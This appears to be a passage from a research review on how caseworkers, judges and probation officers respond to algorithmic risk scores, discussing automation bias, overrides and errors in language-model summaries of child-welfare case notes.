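The Colorado teams were about as likely to investigate a low-scoring child as a high-scoring one, and seeing the scores hardly changed this. Grimon and Mills give two reasons why the teams may not have been choosing badly. A serious new allegation can require an investigation whatever the family's history, and 30 per cent of the children with the highest score had already had an investigation in the previous year, so another might have added little.

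Within each level of risk, however, the teams with scores seem to have chosen better, investigating more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who stayed healthy. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from having to piece together a family's past, which left them freer to consider what had changed. In their notes, the teams with scores paid more attention to family structure and recent changes. The benefits came mostly in complicated cases.

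Suppose two families both score 15 and both have long records. In one, a teacher has reported that the child has no winter coat. In the other, the mother's new partner has just moved in and the child has become withdrawn. A team cannot use the score to choose which family to visit. But if the team already knows that both records are long, it can spend its few minutes on the coat and the new partner.

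In Colorado, the score seems to have directed teams' attention towards facts it did not contain. Green and Chen proposed a different attention effect, in which a score makes people care more about risk. The evidence for the Colorado explanation is less direct than the evidence on hospital visits, because it comes from written notes, which may not record everything that influenced a team.

The teams did not investigate more high-scoring children, even though staff usually wrote the score in their notes, where anyone who later reviewed a closed case could have seen that a child had scored 19. Teams that feared defying the score would have investigated more of these children. Staff may have been less afraid because team members shared responsibility for each decision, managers had trained staff not to decide on the score alone, and the county had no rule that made investigation the default for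 high scores. Limited time and money may also have stopped the teams from investigating more families, even if some members wanted to.

Grimon and Mills estimate that requiring teams to investigate high-scoring children would probably have done worse than letting the teams use their judgement. The estimate comes from a simulation, because the trial did not include that rule.

#### Low scores for black children

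The clearest evidence that the score changed investigations is for black children with below-average scores. Without the score, teams investigated these children much more often than other low-scoring children, but with it they investigated both groups at similar rates. Grimon and Mills suggest that the low score prompted staff to compare a black child with other low-risk children instead of with a stereotype of black families.

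A low score could also have made staff more willing to close the case, because if the child later came to harm, the team could point to a note showing a score of 3. The trial can't separate these explanations. It included only 170 black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

Gaps in the harm index by race, ethnicity, sex and income were also an estimated 50 to 80 per cent smaller in the group with scores, but chance could explain these reductions. Earlier versions of the paper reported a much firmer result, which Grimon and Mills have since traced to an error in how a statistical command handled their data.

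### Do more foster placements mean better targeting?

Baron and colleagues interpret the Northampton result as evidence that the score helped supervisors focus their limited attention on the children who needed it most. If fear had made supervisors stricter with everyone, foster placements should have risen among lower-risk children too, but those placements changed little.

That pattern does not rule out defensive practice. McLaughlin and Spiess's model, in which the penalty for a mistake grows with the score, also predicts extra placements mainly at the highest scores.

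The fall in later reports is better evidence of good targeting, but part of it could come from placing more children in foster care, however they were chosen. Suppose each group contains 100 very high-risk children, and half of those who stay at home are reported again within a year. If the score leads to 10 extra placements, and nobody reports children in foster care, there will be about 5 fewer reports even if supervisors picked the 10 children at random. A fall of 8 reports would suggest that supervisors picked children in particular danger, or that the extra services helped families whose children stayed at home.

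The study's abstract gives the direction of each change but not its size, so readers can't tell how far the fall in reports exceeds what foster care alone would produce. The results for the highest-risk children are probably also much less precise than the total of 4,752 referrals would suggest. If those children made up a tenth of the total, each group would contain about 240 of them. With a placement rate of 15 per cent, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The margin would be wider if the analysis allowed for siblings, who often go into care together.

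Hospital records would help settle the question, because admissions depend less on the agency's own decisions than reports and placements do. Researchers should count injuries among all the highest-risk children in each group, including those in foster care. Comparing only the children who stayed at home would be misleading, because the extra placements in one group would have removed some of its most endangered children. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills found no clear change in repeat reports even though hospital visits fell, so the two measures can give different results.

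Even if the extra placements prevented injuries, they might not have been justified. If, say, 20 additional placements prevented 2 serious injuries, people would disagree about whether that was worth it, and more would object if many of the children missed school or moved repeatedly between foster homes. Researchers would also need to measure those harms to judge whether supervisors were over-cautious. They could check how often family courts rejected the extra removals and how soon the children went home. Many quick returns would suggest that supervisors had removed children who could have stayed with their parents.

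We could not infer the supervisors' motives even from good results, because a supervisor who removes a child out of fear may still have removed the right child. The result matters more for the children, but knowing the motive would help predict what would happen if the agency raised the scores of thousands of families. A frightened supervisor would respond to the new scores even if they were less accurate.

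Northampton's supervisors may have reacted more strongly to high scores than Colorado's teams because they were more personally answerable for each case. But the decisions also differed, since Colorado's teams were choosing whether to send someone to look at a family, usually based on a single report. Once an agency is considering services or foster care, a high score may be harder to disregard, and the supervisor may have fewer other cases to attend to.

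### How staff explain away a score

Eiermann and colleagues studied team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, that help explain why scores often have little effect. The county filmed 52 meetings soon after it introduced its tool, and 41 of the recordings survived. Only some teams, chosen at random, could see the score.

The staff's habit of dismissing middling scores is partly sensible. A family with a middling score resembles many other reported families, which the team would probably have assumed anyway. But the scores can also mislead. In Douglas County, even a score of 20 meant only a 35 per cent chance of removal within two years. In the Colorado trial, a score of 20 meant a 48 per cent chance and a score of 15 only 14 per cent. Teams in that trial knew that risk rose steeply near the top of the scale, but they seem to have discussed the score and not the percentage, although the screen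 showed both.

When a score differed from their view, the Douglas County staff said the tool gave too much weight to old records or particular risk factors and didn't account for context. These are fair criticisms of a tool that runs on past records, but they apply to every score it produces, so staff could use them to dismiss any score they didn't like. Researchers would have to compare how the children fared afterwards to find out whether staff were right to dismiss the scores.

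Staff did not object to the tool in principle. They looked at the score, discussed it and then mostly did what they had already intended to do. Scores changed only two decisions. Both scores were high, as would be expected if staff feared defying a warning, but two cases are too few to show a pattern. Staff also knew that a camera was recording them, so a worker who explained aloud why a score was too high was putting a defence on record, whether or not they meant to.

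These transcripts come from a larger trial by Fitzpatrick and colleagues. According to Grimon and Mills, that trial found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates. It could not reliably detect effects on children, partly because of the pandemic. It also randomised by team and day rather than by family, so the same family could be in the group without scores in March and the group with scores in May.

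Grimon and Mills's results seem hard to reconcile with transcripts in which scores almost never changed a decision. A score may change which questions a team asks, and so change the decision without anyone mentioning the score as a reason. Or chance may have exaggerated the benefits in the Colorado trial. Repeating the trial in a second county, with hospital records and recorded meetings, would test both explanations.

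### Meetings with and without the tool

Haim and Vaithianathan studied a large county in the western United States that introduced a risk-scoring tool in December 2021. Because of a technical limitation, teams could see a score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones.

Haim and Vaithianathan report that the tool made teams less likely to investigate low-risk families, but no more likely to investigate high-risk ones. After adjusting for supervisors, dates and types of case, they estimate that investigation rates were about 9 percentage points lower in the low-risk and medium-risk categories. When teams investigated low-risk families, they also tended to choose an informal assessment over a formal investigation, which can put a parent's name on a state register. If these results are right, lower scores gave staff a reason to be more lenient.

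The evidence for this is weak, however, because Haim and Vaithianathan could only compare mornings with afternoons after the tool's launch, and any differences could have had other causes. The paper's abstract describes comparing the gap between mornings and afternoons before and after the launch. But they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that this was impossible, because unreliable timestamps kept them from telling morning meetings from afternoon ones before the launch.

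The direction of the overall effect is also uncertain. Among 12,243 records from after the launch, morning teams investigated 48 per cent and afternoon teams 37 per cent, although the average score was the same for both. The estimates that show a reduction come from a smaller set of 6,845 records. Because the result depends so heavily on which records researchers include, it deserves much less weight than one from a randomised trial.

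When a team had consulted the score, about 16 of 4,424 children (0.36 per cent) were removed from home within 75 days, compared with about 10 of 7,819 (0.13 per cent) when it had not. Teams chose whether to consult the score, so they may have done so more often when a case already worried them.

The county's screen showed staff a risk category and a colour from green to red, but the county did not tell them what to do about each category. In a small test of whether staff treated the score as advice, Haim and Vaithianathan compared families just above and just below each of the four lines between categories. Families just over the line from "high" to "very high", where orange turned to red, were more likely to get an investigation, and more likely to get a formal one, than families just below it.

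Families just on either side of that line have almost the same predicted risk, so the colour or label is a plausible cause of the jump. The jump also fits McLaughlin and Spiess's idea that people read a high score as an implicit recommendation. But of the other three lines, two had no clear effect, and crossing from "very low" to "low" made an investigation less likely, the opposite of what a warning would be expected to do. With four lines to test, one or two such jumps could be due to chance.

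### Scores during an investigation

Some agencies use risk scores during investigations, when staff must decide whether to confirm that maltreatment happened. In *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, Eiermann (2024) studied more than a million such investigations in 121 counties across eight states, matching similar children investigated before and after the counties adopted a tool.

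The most widely used tool was Rapid Safety Feedback, developed by Eckerd, a child-welfare provider. It estimated the chance that staff would confirm maltreatment again within 12 months. If the estimate was above 50 per cent, the caseworker had to review the evidence in depth and a supervisor had to read the file independently. The supervisor's involvement could improve the decision and also make the caseworker more anxious about being lenient.

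After counties adopted tools, confirmations fell by about 1 per cent overall. They fell among low-risk children but rose among high-risk children, many of whom came from families on public assistance. They also fell among black and Hispanic children, and did not change significantly among white children. The effects varied between counties. The rise among high-risk children resembles the Northampton result and has the same two possible explanations. Closer review may have uncovered maltreatment that staff would otherwise have missed, or caseworkers may have confirmed doubtful allegations because they knew a supervisor would read the file.

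Eiermann found no drop in later confirmations, though a drop would be likely if the extra confirmations had brought help to the right families. But a family with one confirmation may also attract closer attention, which makes a second easier to find and could hide a real improvement. A county that buys a tool may also retrain its staff or change its policies at the same time, which further weakens the before-and-after comparison.

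Illinois stopped using Rapid Safety Feedback in December 2017, after its child-welfare department had spent $366,000 on the program. Beverly Walker, who directed the department, told the Chicago Tribune that the tool "didn't seem to be predicting much", according to the Associated Press (2017). Her main complaint was that it had failed to predict the "bad cases", the children who did come to serious harm.

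The tool rated about 4,100 children at 90 per cent risk or higher, The Chronicle of Social Change reported. If their chance of death or serious injury had been 90 per cent, about 3,700 of them would have died or been seriously injured.

Eckerd replied that 4,100 was less than 3 per cent of the more than 150,000 cases it had analysed over two years, and that the 369 at the highest risk were less than a quarter of 1 per cent. This reasonably answers the charge that the tool flagged too many children, but it does not show that the tool's risk percentages were accurate or explain why it missed the cases that concerned Walker. The list could still have been useful if the flagged children were in more danger than others, but for that the department needed a ranking, not a figure of 90 per cent.

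A caseworker who leaves a child at home at "90 per cent risk" will find the decision almost impossible to defend if the child is hurt. But a department that treats thousands of such warnings as emergencies will have less time for everyone else, including children in danger whom the tool missed. The news reports covered the tool's predictions but not caseworkers' decisions, so they don't show whether staff in Illinois became stricter or learned to ignore the warnings.

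After dropping the tool, the department began to change how it linked its investigation records. It also considered asking for a legal change so that it could keep records of unproven allegations. Those records might help a caseworker notice a pattern of harm, but they would also give some families a longer history, which could count as a sign of risk when a later caseworker or model assessed them.

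## Do officials follow scores that are wrong and reject scores that are right?

Officials make both mistakes, but how often they make each one varies by job. When a software fault distorted the scores in Allegheny County, screeners rejected wrong scores more often than right ones. Most bail judges in one large city, however, did worse when they overrode an algorithm than they would have done by following it. The clearest examples of people following bad advice come from flight simulators and medicine, where researchers know the right answer.

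### New errors in the cockpit

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the idea of automation bias while studying how people fly with computerised aids. They distinguished errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the aid did not raise an alert, from errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it or despite evidence against it.

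In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka tested 80 students on a simple flight simulator. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button as they passed points on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding to them. Skitka warned these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

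| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | None given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid prevented about 11 mistakes per student and caused about 6, so the students did better with it overall. A tool can therefore be useful even if it causes automation bias. Whether it is worth using depends on how serious the new mistakes are, and this simulation counted every event equally.

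On average, the students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94. But those who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 pairs of students made about as many errors as 48 students who flew alone. The second student in each pair also had a sheet of multiplication problems to finish, so the experiment tested the effect of adding a busy colleague, and many supervisors are busy too. Telling students that they must check every instruction also made no clear difference. Teaching them about the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of 6, but they still missed as many unannounced events.

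A screener makes an error of omission if she closes a call because the score is low, despite an alarming account from the caller. She makes an error of commission if she sends an investigator because the score is high, despite evidence that the family is safe. The prospect of blame gives her more reason to guard against errors of omission.

### Accountability for accuracy

If people make these errors because they stop checking, holding them accountable might help. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported experiments with students and with commercial pilots. In both, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

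*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that pilots who felt more accountable made fewer errors, but that performance did not change significantly when the researchers made some pilots accountable. This gives some reason to doubt that accountability itself reduced errors, since conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more.

Better evidence comes from a later experiment, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000). Students showed less automation bias if the researchers made them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This suggests that accountability can reduce automation bias, at least among students in a laboratory.

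The students faced a different kind of accountability from bail judges. They answered for many decisions, and both kinds of error counted against them. They could avoid both by looking at the gauges, so checking was the best way to protect themselves. Judges who fear one terrible headline can protect themselves more easily by detaining more people, which requires no checking.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies accountability, told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of it do not improve judgement. People think more self-critically when they expect to answer to an audience they respect, do not know what that audience believes, and are under no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. Officials who fear blame are in nearly the opposite position. A parole officer knows what critics will believe if a parolee commits murder, and would then have to justify a decision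 already on file.

In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) discuss how intelligence analysts who are punished for outcomes they cannot control may retreat to the consensus forecast, reasoning that their bosses can't fire everyone. An official who has a risk score can follow the tool's recommendation for similar protection.

Agencies may still have reason to consider outcomes. Tetlock and Mellers also warn that people judged only on their procedures may put their effort into looking rigorous. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* found that forecasters held accountable for both their methods and their results were more accurate than those held accountable for their methods alone. But forecasters can be scored on a long run of predictions, including those that were too pessimistic. A judge's needless detentions can't be scored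 this way because nobody sees what the detained people would have done if released.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County accidentally showed its screeners some false scores, an experiment no agency would run on purpose. After the county introduced its screening tool in August 2016, a fault in the live system returned zeros for some facts about a family, such as entries in its past records. Most scores were still correct or nearly so, but some were much too low or too high.

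*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compared the score each screener saw with the one the tool should have shown, for calls up to December 2017, excluding those that the law required the county to investigate. Among families with the same displayed score, screeners investigated at different rates depending on whether that score was right, so they were not simply following the number on the screen.

| What the screener saw | Accuracy of the display | Share investigated |
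|---|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 | Too low | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Correct or too high | About 30% |
| "Mandatory" label | All cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label | Label was wrong | 57% |

Closing a call with this label required a supervisor's approval, but screeners and supervisors still closed a third of these calls, and a larger share of those labeled by mistake. They were about as likely to investigate a family that should have had the label but did not as one that had it, even when the family's displayed score for the risk of foster care was more than 12 points too low.

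The investigators' later decisions suggest that the screeners were often right. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15 whom screeners sent for investigation, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others. The investigators never saw the score, so they weren't simply agreeing with it.

The screeners had two sources of information that the fault did not affect: the caller's account, which the tool never used, and the family's records, which they could look up themselves. If the live system wrongly counted a mother's earlier child-protection cases as zero, the screener could still read about them. Many screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to judge a file without a score. Staff hired later may not have this skill.

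None of this shows that screeners noticed the fault. They could not see which facts had gone into a score, so they had little chance of spotting a wrong zero. A screener who read the records and gave the score little weight would have produced much the same pattern. But the screeners did not ignore the tool altogether, since the share of families qualifying for the label that they investigated rose from 58 per cent before the tool to 71 per cent after it.

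Another weakness of the comparison is that the researchers recalculated the correct scores later, from records that could have changed by then. For example, the county might have identified a different adult as the suspected abuser. If an investigation uncovered facts that raised the recalculated score, the original would look too low even if it had been correct when the screener saw it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* describes such changes as less important than the fault itself, but they may have exaggerated the screeners' success.

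Screeners were much better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. In the highest score band, they investigated families with inflated scores less often than families with correct scores. In lower bands, they investigated both about equally often. Over-caution would produce this pattern, but inflated scores may also have been harder to spot. When a zero hides a criminal record, the screener can still find the record in the file, whereas a file with an inflated score may contain nothing unusual.

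Staff in Maryland sometimes miscalculated the sentence that the state's guidelines recommended. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* summarises research which found that judges there tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low for violent offences and to discount those that were mistakenly high. A low recommendation may have protected judges from blame for leniency, or they may already have thought the guidelines too harsh.

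### Are judges right when they override?

Officials in Allegheny corrected some wrong scores by overriding them, but officials can also make new errors by overriding scores that are right. To find out which happens more often, researchers have to measure a judge's accuracy separately from the judge's strictness, because a judge who jails almost everyone will look accurate.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions after violent arrests and compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge hears 100 cases and releases 70 people. The algorithm would release the 70 with the lowest risk scores. If 60 people are on both lists, the judge has released ten people the algorithm would have jailed and jailed ten it would have released. The judge has done better than the algorithm only if the ten people the judge released behave better than the ten jailed people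 would have.

The first ten are in jail, so nobody sees how they would have behaved if released. But cases in this city reached judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The behavior of people released by lenient judges therefore shows how others with the same scores would probably have behaved. Angelova and colleagues extrapolated from this to estimate what would have happened if judges had released everyone, then used that estimate to calculate the misconduct rate for the algorithm's choices.

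About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of their overrides were no more accurate than picking defendants at random. The other 10 per cent, about six of the 62 judges, did better.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes how Angelova and colleagues searched the case reports for what the six better judges knew. These judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did little to predict whether they would misbehave. So some judges had useful information that the algorithm lacked, while others were misled by the extra information they had. Because the better group had only six judges, these differences are only weak evidence.

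The result also depends on using the algorithm's definition of misconduct. A judge who worries mainly about violence may knowingly release someone likely to miss a court date and jail someone who is less likely to commit misconduct overall but more likely to hurt a partner. That judge will look inaccurate on a measure that treats a missed hearing like a new arrest.

Other evidence suggests that judges do misread risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise work by Kleinberg and colleagues, who built their own algorithm and compared its predictions with the decisions of judges who had not seen them. The judges released defendants with a 75 per cent risk of misconduct almost as often as those with a 48 per cent risk. Among high-risk defendants, they were most likely to release those whose current charge was minor, and they treated low-risk defendants as dangerous when the charge was serious. In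 a simulation, the algorithm could have cut crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7 per cent without increasing detention, or cut detention by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime.

Kleinberg and colleagues attribute such errors to judges giving too much weight to whatever is most salient, such as the current charge. Fear of blame could also contribute, because a newspaper reporting on a judge's mistake would probably mention that charge.

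A high override rate does not by itself show that officials are stubborn, because the tool's recommendations may be wrong. In the Wisconsin trial of the Public Safety Assessment, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool's recommendations alone were less accurate than the judge's unaided decisions. Following them would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have reoffended, so a judge who overrode the tool would often have been right.

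### Ignoring the tool, or following it selectively

Some officials hardly use the tool. Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other officials in Pennsylvania for *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored a new risk assessment for sentencing, which some called "useless". She attributes this more to how the courts worked than to fear of algorithms. For instance, the state had weakened the tool after years of opposition and informed judges about it poorly.

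Officials can also agree with a tool's recommendations without being influenced by them. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judge in the Wisconsin trial followed 70 per cent of the recommendations shown, but made much the same decisions in cases where the assessment was hidden. The judge must have agreed with most of those recommendations anyway.

Habit may explain some of this, because a score can do little to change a decision that already rests on one or two other factors. Judges say they weigh many facts when they set bail, but an early study by Ebbesen and Konecni found that they relied almost entirely on what the prosecutor recommended. In an experiment by Dhami and Ayton, a simple two-factor rule best described the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants.

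Officials could also follow a score when it confirms what they expect of a group and dismiss it when it doesn't, which researchers call selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested this in an experiment with 904 members of the public in the Netherlands (*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, 2023). Participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert made no clear difference.

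The same design did not produce this pattern among 1,345 civil servants. They took part soon after a national scandal in which the authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to police childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to bias. That is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out that civil servants are less prone to selective adherence than the public.

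Court records show patterns that selective adherence would produce. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which judges overrode low-risk and moderate-risk ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, in Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found judges departed from the tool's advice towards longer sentences for black offenders. Judges who trust a low score less when the defendant is black would produce these patterns, but so would judges who responded to facts about the cases that the researchers could not see. The Dutch experiments are therefore useful, despite their invented cases, because chance decided who saw which advice.

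### Do judges rely on tools too much?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest that judges over-rely on scores. They cite frequent overrides and the small effect found in the Wisconsin trial. Their review is not systematic, and most of the research it covers comes from the United States.

The conclusion is fair if over-reliance means doing whatever the tool recommends, but it does not rule out automation bias. A judge could override 30 per cent of recommendations and still accept every mistaken one. The judges in Angelova and colleagues' study could have both rejected correct recommendations and followed wrong ones, since people whose overrides are no better than random will leave many of the tool's errors in place. To measure automation bias in court, researchers would need to know which recommendations were wrong when the judge saw them, as they did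 in Allegheny and Maryland.

Medical researchers can test this more directly because they often know the correct answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff, nearly all qualified pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The staff did this first without AI and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, a threshold that matters for one kind of genetic test.

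Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent. This means that in 38 of the 560 assessments made with the AI, someone who had answered correctly alone switched to the AI's wrong answer. Some of the 560 first answers were wrong, so the share of correct judgements that the AI overturned must be higher than 7 per cent.

Neither figure shows how often people gave in when they had been right and the AI was wrong. That rate should be calculated from those cases alone. If there were, hypothetically, 100 of them, the rate would be 38 per cent.

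People also switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one in 29 cases. Switching to the AI's answer about which side of the threshold an image fell on therefore caused slightly more errors than it corrected. But the AI made people's estimates more accurate on average. Without a time limit, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points.

Some of the 38 switches may have had nothing to do with the AI, because people often give a slightly different estimate when they see the same image again. Nobody in the experiment repeated the task without the AI, so it is unclear how many of the switches were ordinary inconsistency.

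Half the images came with a ten-second limit. People switched to a wrong answer 19 times with the limit and 19 times without it, but their average error in those cases was 28 percentage points with the limit and 19 without. They also gave the AI's estimate more weight in general when time was limited. More experienced staff gave it less weight. If the pattern carries over, a new screener with a queue of calls is more likely to show automation bias than a judge with 20 years on the bench.

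Automation bias may not carry over to risk scores, because the tasks differ. A pathologist could in principle count the cells and a student pilot could look at the gauge, but a judge cannot check whether a defendant will come to court next month. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* notes that researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks like the pathologist's and the pilot's, and mostly found people ignoring good advice in tasks that involve predicting human behaviour, as risk scores do. That makes the review's conclusion plausible for judges who are free to disagree, but hardly plausible for immigration officers, who almost never overrode a recommendation to detain.

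### Summaries and notes drafted by AI

Language models bring casework closer to the first group. Agencies in UK probation, Canadian prisons and child welfare have begun to try them for summarising files or drafting assessments. A summary can be plainly wrong about what a file contains, and a worker can find the mistake by reading the file, though the summary is meant to save them from having to do so.

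A probation officer who reads only a summary has nothing to check it against. Allegheny's screeners could correct a bad score because they still had the caller's account and the original records. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* raises a similar worry about showing screeners the facts behind a score. If the screeners had seen a list of those facts, they might have spotted the fault in the score, or they might have trusted the list and stopped opening the records.

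*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a language model made mistakes when processing child-welfare case notes. The researchers worked with a large Canadian agency that wanted to know why some families stayed under its supervision for so long. They gave the model 6,031 notes from 100 cases. The model summarised each note and then classified whether it showed work towards a goal in the family's plan, such as a father learning to control his anger. For comparison, one researcher read and labelled every note, and asked colleagues at the agency about unclear ones.

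| Length of case | Irrelevant notes the model counted as relevant | Relevant notes the model missed |
|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 27% | 14% |
| 146–232 days | 32% | 14% |
| 233–387 days | 47% | 15% |
| 388 days or more | 38% | 13% |

The model often counted any mention of safety or support as work towards a goal about safety or support. Because the researchers had removed people's names, it also credited one parent with something the other had done. It missed relevant notes when it didn't recognise the initials of a hospital or the name of a psychiatric form. These mistakes could lead a supervisor to think that a family was making progress when nothing had changed, or that a mother who had gone into hospital for treatment had ignored her plan.

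The percentages are weak evidence about the best current systems, because the researchers used a small version of Llama 3.1 that they could run on their own computers to keep the notes private. Some of the errors were also debatable. In one case, the plan called for a mediator to settle a dispute between separated parents, but a caseworker reluctantly did the job herself, and the researchers had to discuss whether that counted.

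Moon and colleagues measured the model's errors but did not test how many a caseworker would have caught before signing, which determines what ends up in the file. Suppose a model drafts 100 notes, ten of them with a serious mistake, and staff correct six of the ten. Staff have missed 40 per cent of the serious mistakes, but only 4 per cent of the final notes contain one. An agency that reports only the 4 per cent could make its staff look like more careful checkers than they are.

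A good test would give caseworkers drafts with known mistakes and compare the signed versions with the original records. Some mistakes should make a family look safer and others more dangerous, because fear of blame may lead staff to check more carefully for the first kind. Researchers should also compare the results with notes that staff write themselves, since people leave things out too.

Asking staff whether they checked would not be enough, because they may misremember. Mosier and colleagues report in *Automation Bias* that when pilots described the decisions they had made in a flight simulator, they often remembered warning signs that had never appeared. An officer who reads a fluent draft a day after a home visit could similarly remember the visit as the draft describes it, and sign a false account believing it was true.

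## When probation and parole officers override a score, do they raise or lower it?

When federal probation officers in the United States override a risk score, they almost always raise it. In the largest study of their overrides, about 99 per cent of the changes were upward. Parole officers in Georgia moved some people up and others down, and probably moved more down than up. Critics can blame either group when someone under supervision commits a serious crime, so the risk of blame alone doesn't determine whether officers raise or lower a score.

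### From a score to a level of supervision

Federal probation officers supervise people who are serving probation or have left federal prison, and score them with the Post Conviction Risk Assessment. In the version covered in the main studies, 15 items about the person's criminal record, work, drug use, relationships and attitude add up to a score from 0 to 18. A score of 0 to 5 means low risk, 6 to 9 low/moderate, 10 to 12 moderate, and 13 or more high.

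The category sets the level of supervision. Someone at the lowest level has about one contact a month, and someone at the highest has more than three. Some contacts are meetings at the office or at home, and others are conversations with an employer, a relative, a treatment provider or the police.

The court or parole board imposes conditions separately from the level of supervision. The Department of Justice's *Report on Resources and Demographic Data for Individuals on Federal Probation* (2023) lists drug tests and limits on movement as typical conditions. *Parole Early Release*, a study of Pennsylvania, adds curfews, drug treatment and placement in a halfway house. A higher level of supervision doesn't itself add conditions, but it gives the officer more chances to discover that someone has broken one.

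According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *An Overview of the Federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment* (2018), officers can use a "policy override" for sex offenders, persistently violent people, people with severe mental illness and young people with long records. For anyone else, they need a "discretionary override" and must write a comprehensive justification. A supervising officer must approve either kind.

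The rules allow changes in either direction. But the guidance in force during the main studies recommended that officers first put sex offenders at the highest level, investigate them, and then lower those who turned out not to belong there.

### Almost every federal override is upward

In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) examined the first assessments of 259,571 people between 2012 and 2017. Officers overrode the score for 27,480 of them, or 10.6 per cent. People convicted of sex offences made up 3 per cent of the caseload but 26 per cent of the overrides.

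| Type of override | People | Share moved up | Accuracy of original level | Accuracy of new level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, sex offender | 12,321 | Almost all | 66% | 51% |
| Policy, other | 1,931 | Almost all | 63% | 60% |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 98% | 67% | 63% |
| All overrides | 27,480 | 99% | 67% | 56% |

The accuracy figures, like those for the Colorado child-protection score, are based on random pairs of people, one whom police rearrested within two years and one whom they did not. They measure how often the rearrested person had the higher risk level. Ties count as half, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The figures cover only the tenth of people whose scores officers overrode, so the accuracy of the system as a whole fell by much less.

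Most of the loss in predictive accuracy came from the sex-offender overrides, and the guidance made that loss almost inevitable. Officers moved 93 per cent of these people to the highest level, so the level could hardly distinguish those more likely to reoffend from the rest. Discretionary overrides, where officers used their own judgement, reduced accuracy by only 4 percentage points.

Among people whom the score put in the two middle categories, who could have been moved either way, about 98.5 per cent of overrides were upward. The fact that low-risk people can't be moved down therefore doesn't fully explain why so few people were. Officers lowered the category of 33 of the roughly 22,000 people in the high category.

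The table separates policy overrides from discretionary ones, but officers sometimes give policy reasons for discretionary overrides too. For *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (2016), Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten searched the written justifications for 3,121 discretionary overrides and found a policy reason, such as a sex offence, in 45 per cent of them. About 95 per cent of the rest raised the risk level, so officers leaned strongly towards strictness even when they gave no policy reason.

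These numbers still reflect more than what officers wanted, because a request becomes an override only if a supervisor signs it. A supervisor who approves a lower level may have to answer for it too, and some officers may have stopped requesting overrides.

### Had the officers seen something the score missed?

If officers raise the scores of people who are more dangerous than their scores indicate, those people should reoffend more often than others with the same original score. The 2016 study compared arrests over the next 12 months.

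| Original risk category | Rearrest rate, no override | Rearrest rate, moved to high |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Low/moderate | 10.9% | 10.8% |
| Moderate | 21.0% | 21.0% |

People whom the score rated high had a rearrest rate of 32 per cent, while the rate was much lower among those whom officers moved into that category. The pattern was similar for violent arrests, which matters because an officer who raises a sex offender's level is probably worried about serious crimes rather than minor ones.

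The table could mean that the officers' extra information was worth little and the closer supervision did little. It could also mean that the officers correctly picked more dangerous people and closer supervision brought those people's rearrest rate back down. In the larger study, Cohen and colleagues reject the second explanation because the overall rearrest rate was 15 per cent whether they sorted people by original or new level. That argument fails because both totals count the same people and would match however well supervision worked. A better reason to doubt it is that supervision would have had to cancel the extra danger almost exactly in all three categories.

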